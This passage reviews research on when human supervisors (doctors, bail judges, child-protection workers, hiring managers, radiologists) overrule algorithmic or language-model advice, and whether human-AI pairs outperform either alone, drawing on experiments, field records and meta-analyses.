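In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which facts the algorithm used, but not how it used them. This reduced prediction error by 25%. In a third, they encouraged participants to stop averaging and to adjust the algorithm's prediction only to account for their private information. This reduced error by 34%. Following this advice, the manager would start from 100 for both products, add 30 to the first for the festival and leave the second prediction unchanged.

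People who know which facts the algorithm used can work out which of their own facts it lacked, but they learn little about how accurate it is. Their improvement therefore suggests that much of the error came from how they combined its prediction with their own. The experiment doesn't show whether professionals would improve as much, since they may have trouble separating a fact only they know from an overall impression.

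### Doctors with language models

Moehring pointed out to Krass that there is no natural Bayesian benchmark for work with generative AI. When a language model gives a doctor a diagnosis with reasons and references, it's hard to say how much that should change her opinion. Researchers can still compare the doctor alone, the model alone and the two together.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 16 multiple-choice questions to each of 46 doctors who treated skin conditions. The doctors answered, saw a language model's answers with passages from guidelines or textbooks, and could then change their own. They were right 70.8% of the time at first and 82.6% after seeing the model's answers. From the researchers' counts, the model was right in 87.5% of the same 736 cases, so the doctors would have done better still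 by always accepting its answer.

The doctors' final answers corrected 31 of the model's errors but replaced 67 of its right answers with wrong ones. The doctors would have been right 94% of the time if they had always known whether to keep their own answer or take the model's. They therefore had enough information to do better with the model than either did alone, but they didn't choose well enough between the two answers.

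The doctors chose between their own answer and the model's partly by whether the passages seemed to support the model. When a doctor was wrong and the model right, she adopted its answer in 77% of cases if she thought at least one passage supported it, and in 34% if she didn't. When she was right and the model wrong, she kept her own answer in 92% of cases if no passage seemed to support the model, but in only 35% if one did. The last two figures come from just 25 and 23 decisions. The researchers didn't assign the supporting passages at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Every doctor also answered first without the model, so some of the overall improvement may have come from thinking again.

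Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, avoided that last problem by randomly assigning doctors to use internet search alone or with a language model called RaDaR. The 76 doctors who finished the trial diagnosed five cases each. Those with RaDaR were right 49.4% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. In records from four hospitals, RaDaR's five suggestions included the right disease for 48% to 84% of patients. Those were different cases and a more lenient test, so the figures don't show whether doctors with RaDaR did better than RaDaR would have done alone.

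The doctors who used RaDaR also reported high confidence in more of their wrong diagnoses (66%, compared with 27% in the other group). This result was exploratory, but it matters for supervision because a confident doctor has less reason to order another test that might reveal her mistake.

### From single decisions to months of use

These experiments identify errors in how people combine evidence, but they cannot explain why a supervisor's opinion of a machine might fail to improve over months of use. The radiologists may have given the AI little weight because they thought it less accurate than it was, or they may have judged its accuracy correctly and failed to act on that judgement. Agarwal and colleagues leave this open. Only 16% of the radiologists who answered their final survey called the AI inaccurate, so open distrust is an unlikely explanation, but people can think a tool is good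 and still underrate it.

About 60% of the radiologists had used AI tools before, so some experience evidently doesn't prevent these errors. That experience may not have taught them enough, because in ordinary practice the radiologist's recommendation determines whether a patient has a definitive test, if one exists, so outcomes are missing much as they are in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model. The researchers avoided this problem by having specialists judge every case, which let them measure errors but also left out the process that might keep radiologists from learning.

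The fact-checkers, by contrast, saw the truth every time and still gave their own evidence too much weight, so not seeing outcomes cannot explain their mistake. But the median participant in the first stage spent only 44 minutes on the whole experiment, which may be too short for people to learn how often they are wrong.

To connect these errors with the learning theories, researchers could estimate how much weight radiologists give to an AI's advice and to their own judgement, first when they receive the AI and again several months later. During those months, one group could see the outcome of every case, and another could see outcomes only for cases in which they had recommended action. A third group could also receive regular reports of their own mistakes. If only the third group began to overrule the AI less, the cause would be overconfidence.

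## Records of overruling in working systems

Courts, child-protection agencies and employers have for years let people overrule machines in decisions with serious consequences. Their records show how supervisors behave after using a machine for a long time, which a short experiment cannot. But the records often contain outcomes only for the cases in which somebody acted, so researchers trying to judge whether an overruling was right lack the same outcomes the supervisor lacked.

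### Errors that leave no trace

After an arrest in the United States, a bail judge decides whether to release the defendant until the case ends. Releasing someone counts as acting, because only a released defendant can miss a court date or commit a new offence, either of which researchers call misconduct.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and a machine would also have released 80. They agree on releasing 70, of whom 7 commit misconduct. The judge also releases 10 people the machine would have detained, and 3 of them commit misconduct. In total, 10 of the 80 people she releases commit misconduct, or 12.5%.

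The machine would also have released ten people whom the judge detained. If none of them had committed misconduct, its misconduct rate would have been 7 in 80, or 8.8%. If all of them had, it would have been 17 in 80, or 21.3%. The court's records and everything the judge has seen are consistent with both rates, a difficulty known as the problem of selective labels.

The judge may have detained the ten people because she noticed something their risk scores leave out, and the researcher is trying to find out whether she did. The researcher therefore can't simply assume that they would have behaved like released people with the same scores.

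Assigning cases to judges at random, for example by rota, avoids this problem because each judge then sees comparable defendants. Suppose a more lenient colleague hears another hundred cases and releases all 80 people the machine would release, and 9 of them commit misconduct. The machine's rate is then about 11.3%, so the first judge did worse than the machine. If no colleague is that lenient, researchers can compare misconduct rates for judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of this group and extend the trend to 100%.

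If a court randomly chooses which cases come with the machine's advice, a researcher can tell how much the advice changes the number of people a judge detains needlessly, though not the number itself. Suppose the court shows the judge the advice in a random half of 200 cases, and she releases 70 people in each half. Without the advice, 14 of the 70 commit misconduct and 56 don't. With it, 12 do and 58 don't. The advice has led her to release two fewer people who commit misconduct. It has also spared two people from needless detention, because the two halves contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released, and she released two more of them in the half with advice.

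### Judges who did worse than chance

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used the bail judges' rota in a large mid-Atlantic city to study 62 judges and 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. The judges saw an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation to release or detain. They overruled 18% of the recommendations, detaining 12% of the people recommended for release and releasing 54% of those recommended for detention.

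The researchers compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants, so a judge would not appear less accurate just for being more lenient. Without the rota, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on what they assumed about the detained defendants.

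With the rota, the estimate was 90% (standard error 6 points). Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen the same number of people at random, though this estimate is less precise. Releasing everybody would have led to a misconduct rate of 14.7%, lower than the 15.9% among the people the judges chose to release.

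The algorithm itself did only slightly better than chance. Of the people it recommended for release, 13.8% would have committed misconduct, about one percentage point less than among all defendants. Most of the gap between the judges and the algorithm therefore came from the judges' bad choices.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, so for them overruling produced complementarity. Angelova and colleagues report the same two shares in the abstract of the *Review of Economic Studies* version. The 10% is less certain than the 90%, because it is less than two standard errors from zero. Only 5% of judges did better than a more sophisticated algorithm built from the same facts.

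### A judge who was better than the machine's advice

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court randomly varied whether the judge saw advice from a risk assessment called the Public Safety Assessment. The judge could release people on a signature alone or require cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge went against the advice in about 30% of cases. Showing the advice raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly improve the accuracy of the decisions.

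The court would not clearly have done better by following the algorithm's advice every time. The algorithm was harsher than the judge and would have required cash bail from many more people who would not have committed a new offence. If needless cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then offends, the data favour the judge's decisions. If the ratio is lower, the data don't show whether the judge or the algorithm did better.

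This study and the one from the mid-Atlantic city measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to release as many people as each judge, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the advice as the court gave it, so the algorithm scored worse for being harsh. The Wisconsin algorithm could have ranked defendants better than the judge and still have recommended cash bail too often. The trial also provides little evidence about judges in general, since an earlier analysis of it evaluated only one, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025).

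### Child-protection workers who corrected wrong scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to help hotline workers decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. The algorithm uses administrative records to score each report from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a court will remove a child from home is high enough, the tool marks the report as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

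For some time, a software fault fed the tool wrong inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). Workers declined to investigate 34% of all reports marked as mandatory, and 43% of those the tool had marked by mistake.

Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, but for only 15% of the others. The second comparison suffers from selective labels, because nobody knows what investigators would have found in the families they did not visit.

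The workers had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, which still contained the correct information. The records weren't quite private information, since the machine was supposed to have them too. The study therefore shows that people can protect a system against a malfunction, but not that they can correct the errors of an algorithm that works as intended. It also measures the workers' decisions mainly against the corrected score, not against what happened to the children.

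Grimon and Mills provide evidence on both points from a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report, and they could see a similar score for a random half of the families. The teams knew the current allegation, which the algorithm didn't use. The researchers avoided the selective-labels problem by measuring outcomes through hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. The teams did not see those records.

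Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21%. A broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The teams investigated no more families than before, but they chose them better. They found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%, and the children they did not investigate later suffered less harm.

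Surprisingly, the teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated about 30% of children at every level of risk, with or without the tool. The tool gave no explicit recommendation, but one could read it as advice to investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. A flat 30% rate would then mean that the teams went against this advice in about 42% of cases.

The teams had good reasons to overrule the score. State law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the family's history, and forbids one if the allegation doesn't amount to abuse or neglect. A family with a high score may also gain little from another visit, and in the previous year investigators had already visited 30% of the children with the highest score. The teams' notes suggest that the score drew their attention to the family's circumstances. When they could see it, they more often mentioned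 siblings, custody and what had changed since earlier reports. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

The trial therefore shows augmentation. The evidence for complementarity is weaker, because the law did not allow a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills estimated how such a group might have performed, under assumptions that favoured the algorithm. The teams with the score still did slightly better unless investigations were implausibly effective, but the difference was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills also examined whether the teams should have followed the highest scores more often. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and 0.1 above with it, so a rule requiring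 an investigation at that score would have added little.

Elsewhere, supervisors improved outcomes by following the score more closely. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* describes a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

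These results are more encouraging than most. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms and concluded that most research suggests people cannot oversee them reliably. The successful workers in Allegheny and Colorado knew roughly what the score was based on and had specific facts that it omitted or got wrong.

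### Good and poor overrulers in the same system

Many employers use a test to screen applicants but let managers hire whom they like. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced such a test for low-skilled service jobs. Managers learned whether each applicant had scored in the top, middle or bottom group, according to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*. The firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations. An earlier version of *Discretion in Hiring* estimates that the test lengthened new employees' average stay by about 15%.

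Nobody knows how long rejected applicants would have stayed, so the researchers compared managers. Among managers with similar applicants, those who more often went against the test made worse hires on average. This suggests that overruling the test typically did harm, though some managers may have done it well. The researchers also judged hires mainly by how long they stayed, and a manager might reasonably have other aims too.

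Angelova and colleagues found that bail judges who did better than the algorithm overruled it about as often as other judges did, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. The better judges differed in which defendants they overruled it for, and they chose them based on information the algorithm didn't have.

To examine those reasons, the researchers trained a new algorithm to imitate each group of judges using only the facts available to the original algorithm. The better judges outperformed their imitation, while the weaker judges underperformed theirs. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong sign of risk. In a survey, they also gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

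The reason for the better judges' success is still mostly a guess. The additional facts that the researchers coded from the judges' reports explain very little of the better judges' advantage, even though judges in this court usually decided from the report before the hearing. Angelova and colleagues infer the use of private information largely from the part of that advantage that the recorded facts cannot explain.

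If missing outcomes alone caused the harmful overruling, we would expect judges in the same court to share the problem, because they use the same algorithm and none of them sees what a detained person would have done if released. Doubt about the machine also cannot explain why many judges did worse than chance. In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, the doctor overrules the machine because of her own examination, which is less accurate than the machine but still better than guessing.

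More likely, the judges fail to learn when their own rules of thumb are wrong. A judge who detains people without telephones because she believes they won't return to court never sees whether they would have. She would therefore keep her belief however accurate she thought the algorithm was, and judges who began with better rules would keep their advantage. This would fit the differences between the judges, but nobody has tested it directly.

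A court could test this with the researchers' method. Because cases reach judges almost at random, the court could tell some judges, but not others, how people like those they detained had behaved when colleagues released them. If these reports reduced harmful overruling, the lack of information about outcomes would be at least part of the cause.

The court would find it harder to decide which judges to let overrule the algorithm, because the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the good ones reliably. Judges' backgrounds help only a little. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, while sex, race, political party and legal training made no significant difference.

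### Blame and habit

Missing outcomes also cannot explain why judges change their behaviour around elections. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. A judge's opinion of an algorithm's accuracy is unlikely to change just before an election and change back soon after, so fear of blame is a better explanation.

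Albright's study of a natural experiment among Kentucky bail judges also suggests that blame influences decisions. The recommendations changed the judges' decisions even though the algorithm's predictions stayed the same, as McKay reports in *Who decides?* (2025).

Both examples show that blame affects how often judges follow advice, but not how much of the remaining overruling blame explains.

A change to the tool used in immigration detention gives some evidence that habit affects how often officers overrule it. Officers decided whether to detain or release people, and a supervisor reviewed the decision. In June 2017, the tool stopped recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that officers became only slightly more likely to overrule its advice to detain, though it now gave that advice much more often. Supervisors offset this small rise by reversing more of the officers'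 decisions to release. People who judged the tool on its merits should have reacted more strongly. But officers may also have treated the new advice as an instruction from above, and the overruling rates don't distinguish this from habit.

Some of the bail judges' decisions resemble an overreaction to bad news. After a hearing for an unrelated defendant arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while on release, judges' release rates were 5.4 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The drop came from the lower-performing judges, while the better ones hardly reacted. Release rates had recovered by the fourth shift, so the judges had not permanently changed their beliefs about risk.

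### Whether experience reduces overruling

The evidence on experience is indirect. In the mid-Atlantic city, years on the bench did not predict how well a judge overruled the algorithm. The researchers also compared 54 judges' performance in the first and second halves of their cases. When a judge's first-half cases predicted a misconduct rate one percentage point worse relative to the algorithm, the judge's second-half rate was on average 0.69 points worse. Differences between judges therefore lasted, but all the judges could have improved by similar amounts without changing this result.

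The court's judges still overruled almost a fifth of the recommendations, even though the court had provided risk scores since the mid-2000s, more than a decade before the study. Individual judges may have had much less experience with them, however, and the version of the algorithm in the study dated only from 2016.

In Allegheny County, the share of high-risk reports that workers investigated rose sharply in the month the tool arrived and stayed higher, averaging 71% compared with 58% before. A gradual rise would have been a sign of growing trust in the tool. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) also found no significant change in how consistent call screeners were with one another, but it could easily have missed a real change because it compared only 11 screeners who had handled many reports both before and after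 the tool's introduction.

To detect learning, researchers would need to track how each supervisor's overruling changed as she saw more outcomes. They would also need to know which outcomes she saw, which varies between workplaces.

| Decision | Step that reveals the outcome | What the supervisor may learn otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Bail | Releasing the defendant | Nothing about how a detained person would have behaved |
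| Child protection | Investigating the family | Further reports about the same child |
| Hiring | Hiring the applicant | Usually nothing about rejected applicants |
| Ordering stock for a shop | None needed | Sales and leftovers, but not sales lost to an empty shelf |

Judges may not learn what happened even to the defendants they released. In the mid-Atlantic city, when police arrested someone on release, the new case usually went to a different judge. Just over half of the overrulings were decisions to detain, so nobody could see what those defendants would have done if released. Child-protection workers get more chances to discover a mistake. Callers reported the average child in the Colorado trial 2.2 times within 17 months, so a family that one team left alone often came to the agency's attention again.

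The high base rate in the bail cases also makes it less likely that missing outcomes would keep a supervisor hesitating forever over a better machine. About 85% of the defendants would have behaved well if released, so releasing them was usually right. At a base rate that high, and with the accuracies from the biopsy example, a supervisor who saw the outcomes of her releases would come to trust a better machine. The comparison is rough, because the bail algorithm was much less accurate than the machine in that example.

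Child protection comes closer to the low base rate that the theory requires. In Allegheny County, workers investigated about 45% of reports after the county adopted the tool, and 44% of those investigations led to services or concerned a family with an open case. Investigating was therefore right for at least a fifth of all reports, although nobody knows how many of the others also needed an investigation. But these workers often had facts the algorithm lacked. In the basic model, a supervisor's own information is never strong enough to justify overruling the better machine. The Colorado teams' success suggests that this assumption fails in child protection, even though the outcomes there fit the model best.

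## Pooled studies of whether the pair beats the better partner

Courts and child-protection agencies seldom let a machine decide alone, so their records rarely show directly whether a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone. Experimenters can test the person, the machine and the pair on the same task, and a meta-analysis combines the results of many such experiments.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so there were 370 comparisons in all. The researchers expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

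On average, the pair did better than the person alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) and worse than the better partner by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). The pairs therefore typically showed augmentation but not complementarity. The comparison with the better partner is slightly biased against the pair when the person and the machine are about equally good. Suppose the person, the machine and the pair would each be right 70% of the time in the long run. In a small experiment, the person might by chance score 68%, the machine 72% and the pair 70%, and the pair would seem to do worse than the better partner.

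### Which partner was stronger

That bias is unlikely to explain the results in cases where the machine was better than the person. In those cases, the pair was 0.74 above the person but 0.54 below the machine. When the person was better, the pair was 0.46 above the person, and so better than either alone.

This contrast depends partly on the definition of complementarity, which requires the pair to beat the better partner. Any improvement on the person's own performance counts if she is the stronger partner, but if the machine is stronger, its help can bring her most of the way up to its level and the pair still falls short. The machines in fact helped people more where the machines were stronger.

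The pair closed about 58% of the gap between the person and a better machine, on a rough calculation that treats both figures as on the same scale. In the biopsy example, the doctor who hesitates forever closes between 50% and 71% of the gap. This similarity only weakly supports de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, because someone who overrates her own evidence or always averages the two opinions would also perform better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone.

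The results also differed by kind of task, and the difference was statistically significant. About 85% of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options, such as whether or not to do a biopsy. On these tasks, the pair scored 0.27 below the better partner. On tasks such as writing a text or making an image, the pair scored 0.19 above the better partner, but that figure comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. Showing people the machine's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no significant difference.

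### Newer experiments with generative AI

*AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 analysis by the same researchers, covers experiments with generative AI. The researchers used AI agents to search for new papers, read them and extract the results. Almost none of the experiments were in the earlier analysis.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pair compared with the person | +0.64 | +0.53 |
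| Pair compared with the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Comparisons with the better partner | 370 | 171 |

The confidence intervals for the two shortfalls overlap widely, so the figures don't show that pairs are getting worse. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the newer shortfall to 0.20.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that the pair did much better than the person alone when the AI was the stronger partner, but not when the person was. When the person is stronger, beating the person means beating the better partner, which is complementarity, so the gain of 0.46 from the older experiments may not carry over to generative AI.

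They also found more complementarity where people and AI handled different parts of a task (p = 0.031). Only three of the older experiments had fixed this division in advance. The finding agrees with the experiments on radiologists and fact-checkers, in which dividing the cases worked better than showing people the AI's estimates. But the researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, so this result could be due to chance.

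Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 analysis tested the AI alone. The others can show that the pair beats the human alone (augmentation), but not that it beats both the human alone and the AI alone (complementarity). The few that tested the human, the AI and the pair may not be typical.

Medicine has even less evidence of this kind. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians with and without a language model. Only two could be pooled for accuracy. With the model, clinicians were right 1.59 times as often, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the model could have made them much less accurate or much more accurate. In studies that also tested the model alone, the pair did not always do better than the model.

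*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of 70 clinicians, shows why the pair should be compared with the machine alone as well as with the person alone. Clinicians with the usual reference tools scored 75%. Those working with a language model scored 85% if they saw its opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first. The model alone scored 90%, but the difference between the pair and the model was not statistically significant. The trial therefore shows that the model helped the clinicians, but not whether the clinicians made the model's diagnoses worse.

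Doctors and language models can nevertheless do better together than either alone. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, researchers combined doctors' and models' diagnoses of more than 2,000 written cases. The combined diagnoses were more accurate than those of individual doctors, single models, or groups of only doctors or only models. No doctor had to decide when to overrule a model. At least on these cases, the two sets of diagnoses must have contained enough different information for the combination to beat either alone.

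### What feedback did to the pair's performance

If people overrule a better machine because they don't see outcomes, showing them the outcomes should help. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by recording whether participants in the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis had been able to learn.

Most participants had little opportunity to learn from experience. The median number of cases was 30, and 332 of the 370 comparisons came from studies with a single session. Only ten papers included participants who found out the right answers during the main task. Those papers supplied 98 comparisons, on tasks such as searching X-rays of baggage, predicting basketball results and sorting recyclables.

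The next table gives the pair's performance relative to the better partner, with the number of comparisons in brackets. The last column gives the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the results are if feedback matters than if it doesn't. As with a likelihood ratio, multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives the updated odds.

| Experiments | Without feedback | With feedback | Bayes factor |
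|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (272) | +0.12 (98) | 2.36 |
| With explanations of the AI's advice | −0.31 (148) | +0.30 (24) | 21 |
| Without explanations | −0.14 (124) | −0.02 (74) | 0.59 |

Someone who started out giving a 50% chance that feedback matters would raise it to 70% after seeing the results of all the experiments. For experiments with explanations, the probability would be 95%, and for those without explanations it would be 37%.

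In de Véricourt and Gurkan's basic model, a supervisor who sees every outcome ends up matching a better machine but not beating it, so the pair's score in the table should rise to about zero. The overall estimate with feedback is compatible with that (95% interval −0.28 to 0.34). But the model doesn't include explanations, so feedback should have helped without them too. The estimates in the bottom row move in the predicted direction, but the evidence slightly favours no effect.

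Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check them against outcomes. Feedback alone can teach a doctor that a machine is right 80% of the time. If she also sees which features of an image led to each recommendation, she may learn that the machine is often wrong about one kind of shadow, and overrule it only in those cases. Learning when to trust the machine, as well as how much, could help the two together do better than either alone.

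The evidence for this is thin. The 24 comparisons that combined feedback with explanations appear to come from only four papers, and comparisons from the same paper tend to share a task and a design. Their average is +0.30, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48, so it is uncertain whether the pair beats the better partner even in these comparisons. In experiments with explanations, feedback made a difference of 0.60, which is better supported, but its interval also reaches zero.

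None of the 74 studies varied feedback at random either, so experimenters who gave feedback may also have chosen tasks on which pairs do well. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time allowing for one other feature of the studies, and the direction of the effects stayed the same. This makes it less likely that any one of those features explains the effects, but a combination of them, or a feature nobody recorded, could still do so. The version published in September 2026, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, has the same estimates but a more cautious title, and describes the results as correlational.

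The analysis might also underestimate what people learned, because most papers report only an average over all cases. If a pair starts ten percentage points below the machine and steadily catches up by the thirtieth case, its average over those cases would be five points below the machine's. In the three datasets where Berger and colleagues could follow participants from case to case, people came to agree more with a better AI only when they had informative signals about it.

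Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not test the main claim of de Véricourt and Gurkan's model. Participants received feedback after every case, after every 30 cases (in four comparisons), or never. The pooled studies therefore compare full feedback with none, whereas the doctor in the model gets selective feedback. Without any feedback, her opinion of the machine would not change.

### A mammography trial without a machine-alone group

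Large medical trials often don't test the machine alone either. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and it marked suspicious areas for them.

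Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. This meets a demanding standard for augmentation because the comparison was with two radiologists, not one.

The trial doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. They achieved complementarity if the AI alone would have detected 75% of cancers at the same specificity, but if it would have detected 85%, they missed cancers that it would have caught. The AI also decided how many radiologists read each mammogram, so the trial tested the whole screening process and can't isolate the effect of overruling the AI.

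Researchers can estimate how well a machine would do alone by running it on old images, which avoids relying on it for any patient's care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 mammograms from British screening services, using 39 months of follow-up to find out who had cancer. The AI detected 54.1% of cancers with a specificity of 94.3%, while the first radiologist to read each image detected 43.7% with a specificity of 95.2%. These figures can't show how the AI in the Swedish trial would have done alone, because that trial used different follow-up and a different group of women. The Swedish researchers could estimate this by running their own AI on their stored images.

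Measured sensitivity in the Swedish trial also depends on which cancers come to light. Gommers and colleagues counted a cancer as missed if a doctor diagnosed it after a clear screen, either before the next screening or within two years. There were 82 such cancers with AI and 93 without. Together with the sensitivities, these counts imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, for known totals of about 420 and 355. The true totals should have been similar, because the researchers assigned women to the groups at random. Some of the extra cancers found with AI would probably have gone unnoticed for more than two years without it, and so would not have counted as missed. Most of the rise in sensitivity therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, since the number missed fell by only 11, which could be chance.

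### Knowing only afterwards

Researchers who test the person, the machine and the pair can measure complementarity only once they know the right answers. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, take this objection seriously. A doctor deciding about a patient cannot check whether she and the machine are doing better together on his case than either would alone, and if she knew the right answer she would not need the machine. A good past record may also become irrelevant when the machine is updated.

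Their reply draws on reliabilism, the view in the philosophy of knowledge that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results. A patient who cannot check a diagnosis may still have good reason to accept it if this way of combining doctor and machine has usually been right. On this view, a record of the pair doing better than either alone is evidence that the process is reliable, to be weighed with other evidence such as staff training and regular monitoring.

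Complementarity, meaning that the pair does better than either partner alone, is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the pair is reliable. A doctor who always followed a perfect machine would be completely reliable, though the pair could not beat the machine. A pair that is right 55% of the time achieves complementarity if its members alone are right 50% and 52% of the time, but nobody should rely on it.

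The reply works only if somebody has an unbiased record of outcomes. Ferrario and colleagues think that hospitals and other users can often get the right answers from routine outcomes or audits, but routine outcomes can mislead. The hesitant doctor in the biopsy example orders a biopsy only when she and the machine both favor one, so she learns the results only for those men. Her records would show the pair and the machine performing equally well, even though the pair's errors do twice as much harm as the machine's. To discover the difference, the hospital would have to follow up the men she sent home.

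Ferrario and colleagues also object that complementarity ignores how large the gain is and what it costs. They propose the measure

net gain = (loss of the better partner − loss of the pair) − λ × cost of working together,

where λ converts the cost into the same units as the loss. In the earlier example of the doctor who feels for lumps, her examination improves on the machine by the equivalent of about two unnecessary biopsies per thousand men. To achieve that, she has to examine the 860 men the machine didn't flag. The pair achieves complementarity, but a hospital could reasonably decide that her time was worth more elsewhere.

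### From thirty cases to years of practice

The 2024 meta-analysis and the reanalysis of feedback mostly cover people who had just started using the machine. All 370 comparisons came from artificial laboratory or online settings. The median of 30 cases is also too few to show whether a supervisor will hesitate indefinitely, since even 50 would not be enough in the biopsy example.

A professional with years of practice may have learned the machine's weaknesses, or may have seen a misleading selection of outcomes in that time. The pooled figures don't show which is more likely. They may also understate how much professionals gain from a machine, because in the 2026 analysis workers recruited through online platforms benefited less from AI than other participants.

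The averages are also a poor guide to any particular workplace. In the 2024 analysis, about 98% of the variation in how pairs compared with the better partner reflected real differences between studies and conditions, not chance. Knowing whether the person or the machine is better helps more than knowing the average, but this can change over several years as developers improve the machine. A doctor who started with a machine that was worse than she was may have been right to overrule it often. If she keeps the habit she formed then after the machine becomes better than she is, she will make the pair worse.
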